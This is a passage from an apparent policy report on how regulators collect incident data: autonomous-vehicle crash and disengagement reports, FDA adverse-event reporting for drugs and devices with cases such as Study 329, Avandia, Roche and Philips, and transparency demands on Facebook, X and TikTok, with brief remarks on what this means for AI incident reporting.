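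The three penalties come to about $2.1 million, which is trivial for a company on which GM had spent billions. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. It stopped all driverless operations in the United States within days, and its chief executive resigned in November. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though the cost of the business and growing competition also contributed to that decision. California could also take Cruise's cars off the road almost immediately, while the federal penalties took about a year. The DMV discovered what it had missed because several authorities were asking about the same crash.

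### California's disengagement reports

California also required companies testing automated vehicles to report "disengagements" every year, and the miles they had driven. A disengagement occurs when the automated system detects a failure and switches off, or when the test driver must take over immediately for safety. Journalists used the figures to rank companies by miles per disengagement, but each company had to decide for itself which takeovers had been necessary for safety.

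Apple's report for 2018 shows how much the choice of what to count could matter. Apple initially counted almost every takeover, and its test cars averaged about three disengagements per mile. In July it began counting only "important" disengagements, meaning those that might have led to a safety incident or a traffic violation. It reported 28 of these in the next 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. The software may also have improved, but most of this roughly 6,000-fold drop must have come from the change in counting.

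The measure also discourages caution, because a company that tells its test drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will look worse than one that tells them to wait. A company can avoid the count altogether by classifying its product as driver assistance. For several years Tesla told the state that it had done no automated test driving on California's roads, although many customers there were using FSD.

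In April 2025 the DMV proposed to replace disengagement reports with data on specific events, such as system failures, hard braking and vehicles that become stuck in traffic. If the state sets the threshold for hard braking, companies have less discretion over what to report than when they judge whether a takeover was necessary. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, police officers can also issue a notice when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic rule. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV, which can therefore learn of violations the company didn't notice itself.

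### What the crash data can show without mileage

California's reports had a denominator but an unreliable count of events, whereas the federal order defines a crash fairly precisely but has no denominator.

NHTSA designed the order to pick out crashes that deserve a closer look, which doesn't require a crash rate. Mileage would also be easier to collect from some companies than others. A robotaxi operator knows exactly how far its cars have driven, while a carmaker with poor telemetry may not know how often its customers use driver assistance. That is a good reason to treat the two groups differently, but not to exempt robotaxi operators from reporting mileage. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise required the company to report its fleet size and mileage, so the agency evidently sees some value in these figures.

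The raw counts are weak evidence of which driver-assistance system is safest because they don't account for mileage. Tesla files the most reports, but, as Electrek acknowledges, its customers probably drive more miles with these systems than any other carmaker's. Tesla's cars may also detect more of their own crashes.

Researchers can calculate a crash rate when a company voluntarily publishes its mileage. Waymo does this, and compares the crashes it has reported under the order with estimates for human drivers. Fortune (2026) cites Waymo's results over 127 million miles, which show 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries than the human estimates. Waymo made these comparisons itself, but outsiders can check its crashes against the federal data and dispute its choice of human benchmark.

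That choice can make a large difference. EVXL's figures imply that Tesla's robotaxis had about one crash per 57,000 miles by early 2026. The answer to how much worse this is than human driving depends on which crashes the human figure includes:

| Benchmark for human drivers | Miles per crash | Tesla's robotaxi crash rate compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate that includes unreported minor collisions | 200,000 | 3.5 times as high |
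| Tesla's figure for minor collisions by its customers | 229,000 | 4 times as high |
| Figure that EVXL attributes to NHTSA | 500,000 | Nearly 9 times as high |

The first row is probably the fairest comparison, because the order covers many minor collisions that human drivers would never report to the police. It is still rough, because city driving involves more collisions per mile than highway driving and the number of robotaxi crashes is small. For a fleet with 17 crashes, the expected number over the same distance could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 27 (a 95% confidence interval, assuming crashes occur independently). The data suggests that Tesla's robotaxis crashed more often than human drivers, but it is too rough to show how much more often.

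Companies can report much lower crash rates when they define a crash themselves. Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles in the third quarter of 2025 for customers using Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system. That is more than 100 times as many miles per crash as its robotaxis drove. But Tesla's figure counts only crashes severe enough to deploy an air bag or similar restraint, and people use Autopilot mainly on highways. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety data.

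The reports are more useful as leads for investigators, but they capture only some of the evidence. When NHTSA investigated whether FSD was breaking traffic laws, for example by failing to respond properly to signals, it cited 62 complaints, 14 reports under the order and 4 media reports. The order doesn't require companies to report near misses, however dangerous, such as a car running a red light without hitting anything. NHTSA learns of these mostly when drivers complain.

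## Adverse-event reports on medicines and medical devices

Unlike NHTSA, the FDA requires medical device manufacturers to report many near misses. It also takes reports about both devices and medicines directly from patients and doctors. Its records are still badly incomplete because doctors never report most drug reactions, and manufacturers have delayed, mislabeled or failed to assess many of the reports they received.

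### The 15-day rule for drugs

Under 21 CFR 314.80, a drug company must report any serious and unexpected adverse event to the FDA within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information.

The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* defines "serious" and "unexpected" events. An event is serious if it results in death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if the patient may need treatment to prevent one of these. An event is unexpected if the drug's current label doesn't list it or if it is worse than the label suggests. For example, if a label mentions only hepatitis, a case in which liver tissue dies is unexpected.

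The company doesn't need to believe that its drug caused the event. The rule covers anything bad that happens in association with a drug, "whether or not considered drug related", including overdoses, withdrawal symptoms and cases where the drug didn't work. A report is not an admission of fault, and the company can still deny that the drug was responsible. This is sensible because a single case rarely proves causation, and a company that had to be sure first might delay reporting indefinitely. The exception is events in studies of drugs already on the market, for which the company has to send a 15-day report only if it concludes that there is a reasonable possibility that the drug was the cause.

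Companies report other events every quarter for the first three years after approval and then once a year. Each report contains a separate entry for every patient, so the FDA gets far more detail than NHTSA gets from a carmaker's totals. But the annual report isn't due until 60 days after the anniversary of the drug's approval. If a company decides that an event wasn't serious, or that the label already covers it, the FDA may hear about it 14 months later instead of within 15 days. Events from studies, scientific articles and foreign sales don't have to appear in these reports unless they were serious and unexpected.

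The rule is strict on paper. Companies must review adverse-event information from any source, investigate every case they have to report within 15 days, and keep their records for ten years. If a company doesn't comply, the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval, which would end its sale.

Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* distinguishes the reports that manufacturers must file from the voluntary "direct reports" that patients and health professionals can send to the FDA through a program called MedWatch. A doctor can also tell the manufacturer, which must then pass the case on to the FDA.

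### Reactions that nobody reports

Drug companies depend on doctors and patients to tell them about adverse reactions, but most reactions go unreported. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached an official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported.

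Doctors were only somewhat better at reporting severe reactions. In general practice, a median of 80% of more serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospitals, the median was 95% even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction that is hard to overlook because the skin detaches from the body. Canada's monitoring program received reports on only 4% of 674 episodes over six years.

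A regulator can't correct for underreporting by multiplying its counts by a fixed number, because the share of reactions that go unreported varies too much. In the middle half of the studies that Hazell and Shakir found, it ranged from 82% to 98%, so one report could represent anywhere from about 6 to 50 reactions. An Australian hospital study of severe skin reactions found reports for 72% of its patients, which would mean fewer than two reactions per report.

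Health professionals mostly have mundane reasons for not reporting adverse drug reactions. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies, most of them surveys. In 86% of the studies, professionals did not know what to report or how, or believed that only serious or unexpected reactions mattered. In 85% they lacked time or motivation, or kept putting it off. Fear of a lawsuit came up in 29%, and in 18% professionals believed that reporting wasn't their responsibility. These are percentages of studies, not of professionals, and surveys are a weak way to find out why people neglect a duty. Training increases reporting, but the effect fades. García-Abeijon and colleagues saw little change since their previous review in 2009.

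Reporting has grown more recently, but *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* still calls the extent of under-reporting unknown. It also notes that reports to the European Union's database have grown mainly because patients and other non-professionals have reported more non-serious reactions. A company that forwarded every report on the day it arrived would still give the regulator a small and unrepresentative sample of adverse reactions.

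### Late reports on drugs

*Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined how promptly companies forwarded the cases they heard about, using the date of receipt that a company must state on each report. The study covered FDA data from January 2004 to June 2014, according to AJMC's *Serious AEs Go Unreported in Stipulated 15-Day FDA Timeframe* (2015).

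Companies missed the 15-day deadline for about 10% of 1.6 million reports. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen, adds that nearly a quarter of the late reports arrived more than 180 days after the company got the information. About 40,000 of the late reports, or one in four, involved a patient's death, and companies were more likely to be late with reports of deaths than with other reports.

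The study couldn't establish why. Companies may have been waiting for autopsy results or medical records. That would be understandable, but it isn't a valid reason under the rule, which requires an initial report within 15 days and lets the company send the rest later.

Ma and colleagues thought that the true figure was probably worse. Healio (2015) quotes them on FDA warning letters that accused manufacturers of classifying serious events as less serious than they were. A misclassified event goes into a periodic report, where it doesn't count as late. The study also couldn't count reports that companies never filed. Rita Redberg, who edited the journal that published it, suggested that the FDA consider revoking a drug's approval or suspending its sales when the company breaks the reporting rules. The FDA can already revoke approval on these grounds, but companies surely know that it would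 find this difficult to do to a drug that many patients need.

### How paroxetine's maker coded suicidal behavior

Companies translate a doctor's or patient's words into standard medical terms before counting adverse events, and the choice of term can hide a danger. In the 1990s the company that became GlaxoSmithKline tested its antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil or Seroxat, on adolescents with depression. The trial, Study 329, had 275 patients, 93 of whom took paroxetine. Staff coded suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability", a term that normally refers to sudden changes of mood such as bursts of crying.

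The 2001 journal article on the trial listed five serious cases of emotional lability among the patients on paroxetine. It mentioned in brackets that these included suicidal thoughts and gestures, but concluded that the drug was generally well tolerated. In 2015, independent researchers led by Joanna Le Noury reanalyzed the trial in the *BMJ*, using the company's full report and a sample of the patients' case records. They counted 11 patients on paroxetine with suicidal or self-injuring behavior.

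An FDA reviewer noticed the odd term in 2002, when GSK was seeking approval to market paroxetine for children, and the agency asked the company to explain it. GSK sent regulators a new analysis in May 2003. Within weeks British regulators advised doctors not to treat depression in under-18s with the drug. The FDA then had outside experts reclassify the events from trials of several antidepressants, without knowing which patients had taken a placebo. About 4% of the young patients on antidepressants had shown suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% on placebo, and none had killed themselves. In 2004 the FDA ordered its strongest warning for the whole class of drugs.

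Whether GSK meant to conceal the risk is still disputed. The coding would have misled a regulator either way, just as GM's inconsistent component codes did. The FDA could correct the coding because it could get descriptions of the individual cases.

British authorities did not prosecute GSK over the delay. In 2008, after an investigation of more than four years, they concluded that the law hadn't clearly required the company to report trial results on a use for which paroxetine had no license, even though that was the use that put patients at risk.

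### GSK's missing data on Avandia

In July 2012 GSK agreed to plead guilty to three criminal charges and pay $3 billion, mostly to settle civil claims. Two of the charges concerned the way it had marketed antidepressants. The third was for failing to report safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia (rosiglitazone) to the FDA between 2001 and 2007. GSK had left certain studies out of the reports that the agency uses to judge whether a drug remains safe. The omitted studies included two that GSK had done because European regulators were worried about the drug's effect on the heart. GSK paid about $243 million for this charge.

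The public first learned of the possible heart risk in 2007, when the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled the results of 42 trials and found that patients on Avandia had 43% higher odds of a heart attack. GSK had disclosed the possible risk poorly, but Nissen and Wolski were able to find many of the trials on a public register that the company had set up under a 2004 settlement with New York State, which had sued it for concealing results on paroxetine in children.

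The FDA had some knowledge of the danger, because GSK had given it a similar pooled analysis in 2006, but neither had told the public. The danger also turned out to be less clear than it had seemed. The FDA restricted sales of Avandia in 2010 but lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after experts re-examined a large trial and found no clear increase in heart attacks. That doesn't excuse the missing studies, because the FDA needed them to settle the question sooner.

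*Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* examined a group of products with very serious side effects and concluded that for ten of them, including Avandia, the FDA had overlooked evidence of harm or the manufacturer had hidden it.

### The reports that Roche never assessed

In 2012, inspectors from Britain's medicines regulator discovered that the Swiss company Roche had about 80,000 reports that nobody had assessed. The reports came from a US program that supported patients taking Roche's drugs. Some dated back to 1997, and the reports mentioned 15,161 deaths in total. When staff heard that a patient had fallen ill or died, Roche recorded this but did not check whether it should report the case to regulators as a suspected side effect.

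That number is alarming, but it is weak evidence that Roche's drugs were unsafe. Many of the patients had serious diseases such as cancer, and the European Medicines Agency said at the time that it couldn't tell whether the drugs had contributed to any of the deaths. The agency reviewed 19 Roche medicines and decided in 2013 that the missing reports did not change its view of the medicines' benefits and risks.

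The European Commission opened a case against Roche, its first under a law that allows fines of up to 5% of a company's annual sales in the European Union, but eventually closed it without a fine. Roche left thousands of deaths unassessed for years and paid no penalty in Europe, which gives other companies little reason to look through their own call records. The outcome may still seem lenient but fair, given the lack of new hazards.

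### When nobody has been hurt

Medical device manufacturers have 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury that one of their products may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that injured nobody when the device "would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury" if the malfunction happened again.

If a nurse tests an infusion pump before connecting it to a patient and it delivers ten times the dose she set, the manufacturer must report the malfunction even though nobody was hurt, because the next nurse might not run the test. By contrast, the drug rule's definition of "life-threatening" excludes any reaction that would have endangered the patient only if it had been more severe.

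Manufacturers file most of the device reports the FDA receives under the malfunction trigger. Of the 4.4 million reports analyzed in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025), 65% concerned malfunctions. Such a trigger could also suit AI systems and other products that fail in risky ways before they hurt anyone.

But the trigger requires a company to predict how dangerous its own product is. FDA guidance limits this discretion a little. Once a malfunction has led to a death or serious injury, the manufacturer should presume that it could do so again until two years have passed without another such case. For a new kind of failure, the company still has to make the prediction itself. It also has more freedom to judge causation than a drug company does. *Why the FDA can’t protect the public* objects that a device manufacturer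 need not report even a death if it decides that the device had nothing to do with it.

### Summary reports and the public database

For about two decades, the FDA's alternative summary reporting program let some manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. The program was meant to reduce the work of handling thousands of near-identical reports on well-known problems. But the spreadsheets did not go into MAUDE, the public database where surgeons and researchers look up device failures.

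The journalist Christina Jewett revealed the scale of this in Kaiser Health News in 2019. In 2016, MAUDE contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while manufacturers had sent nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the summary program. A surgeon who checked the public database would have thought staplers rarely failed. The FDA ended the program in 2019 and published about 5.7 million old reports. The manufacturers had done nothing wrong, as they were using an exemption the FDA had granted them.

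Summary reporting has continued in other forms. Citeline's *Makers Of An Array Of Devices Can Now Report Malfunctions In Summaries* describes a separate program that has let manufacturers of many devices report malfunctions quarterly since 2018. The FDA has also continued to allow other summary reports through exemptions that it never made public, according to Kenner's *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (2026). That article covers a November 2026 *BMJ* study, which found that manufacturers increasingly rely on summary reports.

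These summary reports often contain very little information. In 57% of them, the manufacturer described an event "without identified device or use problem", and in 38% it chose "insufficient information" as the device problem. In 11% it wrongly stated that the report covered a single event, so anyone counting events would miss nearly 12,000. Summaries can save work without losing much if manufacturers complete them properly, but they are almost useless when they identify no problem and give the wrong number of events.

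### How Philips handled complaints about foam

Philips used polyurethane foam to quiet its ventilators and sleep apnea machines. As the foam aged, it could crumble into black particles or release gases, which patients might inhale. In June 2021 the company announced a recall that eventually covered more than 15 million machines.

Between 2011 and April 2021, Philips sent the FDA 30 reports that it attributed to the foam breaking down, none involving an injury or death. But MedTech Dive reports that ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* found Philips had built up thousands of adverse-event reports before it notified the agency.

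After the announcement, FDA inspectors went to Philips and searched its complaints since 2008 for words such as "particles", "debris" and "black". They got more than 222,000 results, though many must have been about something else because the words are so common. At least 14 tests and assessments, dated between 2016 and early 2021, were more damaging because they showed that people at Philips knew the foam might be deteriorating.

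Philips said it had evaluated complaints case by case, which may explain why so many didn't qualify as reportable. A few black specks in one machine don't look likely to kill anyone, so a clerk who considers them alone can decide in good faith that the malfunction isn't reportable. The danger is apparent only when somebody combines the complaints with the laboratory tests, which the reporting trigger doesn't clearly require anyone to do.

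Reports rose sharply once the problem was public. BioWorld counted 48,000 from May to July 2022, including 44 deaths that people associated with the machines. These figures are no better a measure of harm than the earlier 30 reports, because publicity and lawsuits encourage people to report and many users were already ill. Philips' later tests suggested that the foam was unlikely to cause appreciable harm, but the FDA did not accept them as sufficient. In 2024 a US court order stopped the company from selling new sleep apnea machines in the country until it had fixed its safety procedures.

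### How late device reports are

Everhart and colleagues measured late reporting across the industry. For each initial report that manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022, they compared the date the company said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report. The table uses the figures in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

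| Type of event | Reports | Filed after 30 days | Share filed late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |
| All | 4,432,548 | 600,497 | 13.5% |

BMJ Group's headline figure of more than 1.2 million late reports includes 685,094 with missing or invalid dates, some of which were probably on time. Among reports with valid dates, 16% were late. About two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months.

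Device companies reported deaths more quickly than malfunctions, whereas Ma and colleagues found the reverse for drugs. But among reports with valid dates, 22.4% of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9% of those on low-risk devices. Some reports also describe a death as an injury or a malfunction, which makes the figures for deaths less reliable.

Three of the 3,028 manufacturers filed more than half of the late reports, so most companies evidently can meet the deadline. *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) gives the three shares as 25.2% for Becton Dickinson, 19.5% for Medtronic and 10.1% for Dentsply.

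BD told MedTech Dive that its late reports came not from customer complaints but from a review of 2 million service records going back to 2018, which an FDA inspection in March 2020 had prompted. If so, the inspection led to roughly 150,000 reports that BD might otherwise never have filed. BD should have recognized the information in its own records sooner, but it looks worse in the study than a company that never searched its old records.

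This is a problem for one of the remedies that Everhart and colleagues propose, a public list of the manufacturers with the most late reports. The list would embarrass companies that hold back bad news, but also those that go back and correct their mistakes. It would be fairer if it separated the two groups.

Another batch of late reports is harder to excuse. One glucose monitor accounted for about 42,000 late reports, or 7% of the total. Its manufacturer filed other reports on time throughout the period, but filed all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. Everhart told Schneider that because late reports come in such spikes, the FDA "can't really stop it until after it happens".

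### What inspectors, doctors and patients found

Inspections uncovered two of the largest backlogs, at Roche and BD. The inspections at Philips came too late to give a warning, but they revealed the company's internal tests.

Reports through the second channel can also reach the FDA when manufacturers' reports don't. Power morcellators are surgical tools that cut up tissue inside the body so that surgeons can remove it through a small incision. If a woman has an undetected cancer in her uterus, the blades can spread it. The FDA received its first reports of this in December 2013, after the tools had been on the US market for more than 20 years. By then Amy Reed, a doctor whose cancer had spread after such an operation, had begun to campaign with her husband. The FDA issued a warning the following April, and the largest manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, soon withdrew its morcellators. *The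 Wall Street Journal* later reported that a hospital pathologist had warned the company about the risk in 2006.

RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, describes a study of 93 FDA safety warnings about medical devices. Reports from manufacturers, clinicians or patients prompted 44 of them. Another 32 came from routine inspections, evidence of unauthorized marketing or studies that the FDA had ordered. A regulator that only waited for reports would therefore have missed about a third of the problems behind these warnings, or found them later.

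Reports from doctors and patients cannot replace those from manufacturers, which submit more than 95% of device reports. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. Reports from doctors and patients seem most valuable for revealing a new kind of harm, where one persistent doctor can be enough, but they are much less reliable for counting incidents.

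### The FDA's new database

The FDA has recently focused on publishing reports faster. In 2025 it announced a move from quarterly to near real-time publication of drug reports. In March 2026 it launched a single system, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, to replace seven databases that together processed about 6 million reports a year. The FDA planned to include every product it regulates by the end of May. For devices, the public would be able to search reports back to 1986, whereas MAUDE covered only the last decade, according to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026).

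Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises drug and device companies, notes that these companies' reporting duties have not changed. It expects patients' groups, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers to search the data and ask manufacturers more questions, which may improve compliance more than the FDA's enforcement has. But faster publication removes only the delay at the FDA, so if a manufacturer files a report six months late, the public still waits those six months.

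The new system also won't show how many devices are in use. The National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) warned that most of the FDA's device programs had no reliable denominator. Everhart and colleagues want the FDA to rely less on reports. They want hospitals and insurers to record each device's identification number in medical records and claims, so that researchers could look for harm among all the patients who have a device, whether or not anyone had reported it.

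## Transparency reports and data demands on social media companies

Carmakers report individual crashes and drug companies report harm to individual patients, but large social media companies deal with millions of harmful posts, so regulators usually ask them for totals or for written answers about how they find and remove such posts. In Germany, Facebook published a misleadingly low total because it counted only complaints made through a form that few users could find. In Australia, X (formerly Twitter) left questions about child abuse blank and then fought the regulator in court until 2026.

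### Facebook's complaint count in Germany

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect in January 2018. It gave large social networks 24 hours after a complaint to remove an obviously illegal post, and usually a week for less obvious cases. Facebook also had to publish a report twice a year on how it had handled complaints about illegal content (Drabiniok, 2019, *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*).

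Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report* (2018) covered the first six-month reporting period under Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG). Facebook counted 886 complaints about 1,704 pieces of content, while YouTube counted about 215,000 complaints and Twitter about 265,000. Yet CMS Law-Now's *Facebook fined EUR 2 m for infringement of Germany's Network Enforcement Act* (2019) puts Facebook's monthly users worldwide at 2.3 billion in 2018, compared with 2.1 billion for YouTube and Twitter together.

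The difference came from how users complained. A Facebook user could flag a post from the menu beside it, and Facebook would check the post against its own Community Standards. To complain under German law, the user had to find a separate form in Facebook's help pages, and Facebook counted only complaints made on that form. YouTube and Twitter had built the legal complaint into their ordinary reporting menus, so their users were much more likely to come across it.

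Germany's Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the law, fined Facebook €2 million in July 2019. The office considered the legal form "too hidden" (quoted in German by Basic Thinking, 2019) and thought that many of the flagged posts should have been included in the total. It said the incomplete count gave the public a "distorted picture" of the amount of illegal content, according to the business magazine CFO.

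Facebook replied that the law lacked clarity. This is a fair point about flagged posts, because someone who flags a post as hate speech may think it breaks Facebook's rules without thinking it is a crime. But the law's lack of clarity is a poor defense of the hidden form, since NetzDG required a complaint procedure that was easy to recognize and directly accessible.

Even if Facebook had counted every flag, its figure would not have shown how much illegal content was on the site. Twitter took action on only about 11% of the complaints it counted, so most of them were about posts it considered acceptable. The three companies' figures reflect how easy it was to complain more than what people were posting.

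Associated Press (2019) reported that Facebook would appeal "to get the clarity we need" but intended to drop the appeal afterwards. Figures published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, show that the fine still wasn't final at the end of May 2020. By then the Federal Office of Justice had opened about 1,330 cases in response to tips and others on its own initiative, but had fined only Facebook. Basic Thinking puts Facebook's profit for the latest quarter at almost €2.2 billion, so the company would have earned back the €2 million fine in about two hours. The number of complaints Facebook reported didn't recover before the fine. Its *NetzDG* (2019), the report for the first half of that year, gives just 674.

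### Why a US court treated opinions differently from facts

American companies can object to a reporting rule under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people or companies speak as well as its power to silence them. X made this argument against AB 587, a 2022 California law that required large social media companies to report to the state's attorney general twice a year.

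Parts of the law, such as the duty to post terms of service, were uncontroversial. But companies also had to report whether and how their terms defined certain categories of content, and give statistics on the posts they had flagged in each category. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes the list of categories: hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference.

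The outcome depended on which constitutional test applied. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government can fairly easily require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. To compel most other speech, the government must pass strict scrutiny by showing that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive that test. Baughman (2024), in *California's business reporting law for social media companies raises First Amendment issues*, reports that the trial court applied the easier test. The court reasoned that AB 587 only made companies identify the policies they already had and didn't make them adopt any of the categories.

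The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that decision in September 2024. *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024) held that X was likely to win because the category reports were not commercial speech and probably failed strict scrutiny. A company's view of whether a post about election fraud counts as misinformation is an opinion on a contested political question, even though its terms of service may be a fact. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (Goldman, 2024) quotes the court's objection that a company would have to "recast its content-moderation practices" in the state's language.

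Even the statistics depend on judgment, because a company must decide what hate speech is before it can count it. The court suggested less intrusive ways to inform the public. For example, a company could disclose whether it moderates a category of content, without defining that category, or publish a sample of posts it had removed without explaining why.

California settled in February 2025. It accepted a court order that declared the category provisions unconstitutional and stopped the state from enforcing them, and it paid about $345,000 of X's legal costs. Companies no longer have to report their definitions of the categories or statistics on them, but they still have to post their terms of service and submit them to the state.

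The ruling matters for AI because it binds federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. It probably poses little threat to a rule requiring developers to report when their models break into someone's computer, since a break-in is a factual event. A rule requiring them to count how often their models produce "misinformation" would be much more vulnerable.

### Australia's questions to X

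Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can send a company a notice with questions about how it protects users. The company must answer them "to the extent that [it] is capable of doing so." In February 2023, eSafety sent notices about child sexual exploitation to Twitter, Google, TikTok, Twitch and Discord. Twitter had 35 days to answer 31 questions, most of which required a yes or no, or a number, followed by an explanation.

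According to eSafety's *Service Provider Notification to X Corp* (2023), X Corp failed to answer 14 questions properly and left some boxes blank. eSafety's *Second set of tech giants falling short in tackling child sexual exploitation* lists some of the missing information: how quickly X responded to reports of child sexual exploitation, how it looked for abuse in livestreams, and what tools it used to detect illegal material. X also failed to give an adequate answer about how many safety staff it still employed after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and cut jobs.

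When eSafety asked again, X supplied more information, and eSafety concluded that X had held much of it all along. Google also gave poor answers. It responded to specific questions with generic statements and combined figures for separate services, but received only a formal warning.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 22, 2023 | eSafety sends its questions to Twitter, Inc. |
| March 15, 2023 | Twitter, Inc. merges into X Corp. and ceases to exist |
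| March 29, 2023 | Deadline; X sends incomplete answers |
| May 5, 2023 | X sends more information |
| October 3, 2023 | eSafety issues a penalty notice for A$610,500 |
| November 10, 2023 | X goes to court instead of paying |
| October 4, 2024 | The Federal Court rules that X had to answer |
| July 2025 | X loses its appeal |
| May 21, 2026 | The court orders X to pay A$650,000 |

The A$610,500 penalty was A$16,500 for each of the 37 days between the deadline and X's second set of answers. X's main argument against paying was that eSafety had addressed its questions to Twitter, Inc., which no longer existed when the answers were due. X said that only the company that received a notice could have a duty to answer it, and that X Corp. had never received one.

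X had not acted as if it believed this. Its lawyers submitted the March answers in Twitter, Inc.'s name, two weeks after that company had ceased to exist. They told eSafety about the merger only on April 20, in a letter saying that Twitter's liabilities had passed to X Corp. In October 2023, X still acknowledged a duty to comply with such notices.

In *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (2024), Justice Wheelahan applied the law of Nevada, where X Corp. is incorporated. Under that law, the surviving company in a merger takes on all the other company's "liabilities", and he held that this word covers regulatory duties as well as debts. He rejected X's claim that eSafety had extended the original deadline to May 5, because the extension applied only to the follow-up questions. He also rejected X's argument that the penalty notice was invalid because it omitted the place of the offense. eSafety's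 *Full Federal Court rejects X Corp. appeal* reports that the appeal court rejected all of X's grounds.

Regulators do lose cases over which company they named, so the merger argument is less absurd than it may sound. Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Telegram €5.125 million under NetzDG in 2022 for failing to provide a complaint mechanism and to appoint a legal representative in Germany. A court in Bonn overturned the fines because the office had sent them to Telegram FZ-LLC, the company listed in app stores, when Telegram Messenger Inc. very probably ran the service. heise online's *Wrong recipient* adds that the office could still appeal.

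X eventually admitted that it had broken the law. Wheelahan's (2026) final judgment in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* approved a penalty agreed by both sides, close to the legal maximum of A$687,500. He considered it large enough to be "a real deterrent", which seems doubtful given that Musk had bought the company for US$44 billion. X also paid A$100,000 towards eSafety's costs. Excluding its own lawyers' fees, X paid only A$139,500 more after two and a half years of litigation than if it had paid the original notice, which would not have involved any admission.

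Even so, eSafety's notices produced information that no company had to publish in a scheduled report. X disclosed that the share of child sexual exploitation material it detected proactively had fallen from 90% to 75% in the three months after Musk's takeover. Discord said looking for abuse in livestreams would be "prohibitively expensive", although YouTube, TikTok and Twitch were already doing it. X's moderators covered 12 languages, compared with 73 at TikTok.

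Some of the answers are hard to compare because they cover different kinds of content. TikTok said it took five minutes to respond to a report of abuse in public content, while Discord said it took 13 hours to respond to one in direct messages.

In March 2024, eSafety sent another set of notices, about terrorism and violent extremism. Telegram answered more than five months late and received a penalty notice for A$957,780. X asked a tribunal to review whether eSafety was allowed to ask it questions, so eSafety published its findings without X's answers. The tribunal decided that eSafety could ask questions, provided it framed them around the safety expectations under Australian law.

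This round also produced some early data on AI incidents. Google disclosed that in eleven months it had received 258 user reports of suspected dangerous content generated by its AI model Gemini, including terrorist material, and another 86 of suspected AI-generated child abuse material. It couldn't confirm how many of these reports were accurate. The figures don't measure how often Gemini produced such content, because most users who saw it would not have reported it, and those who asked for it had no reason to. But eSafety obtained them by asking a company already subject to its powers, before any law in California, New York or the EU required AI developers to report incidents.

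A regulator can't tell from one-off questions whether a company is improving, so in July 2024 eSafety sent notices to eight companies, including Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as the basis for a series of four reports on child sexual exploitation. The notices combine an information demand's specific questions with a standing duty's regular schedule.

### TikTok's wrong figures in Britain

TikTok gave the British regulator Ofcom a seemingly complete but wrong answer about how many families used Family Pairing, a feature that lets parents control a teenager's account. Ofcom planned to publish the figures in a report to help parents choose between platforms.

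In the law firm Stephenson Harwood's account, Ofcom sent TikTok a final demand in July 2023 after earlier delays, and TikTok answered in September. On December 1, while the two were discussing which figures Ofcom could publish, TikTok disclosed that the data was inaccurate because of a technical problem. Ofcom opened an investigation two weeks later. TikTok promised accurate figures from another source but delivered only partial ones, and not until March 28, 2024, more than seven months after the original deadline, according to Decision Marketing's *TikTok hit by £1.9m fine for data governance failings*.

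Ofcom had to cut a report's section on how well TikTok's parental controls worked, and in July 2024 it fined TikTok £1.875 million. Research Live's *Ofcom fines TikTok £1.875m over information sharing breach* reports that Ofcom blamed TikTok for checking the data inadequately and being slow to flag the problem.

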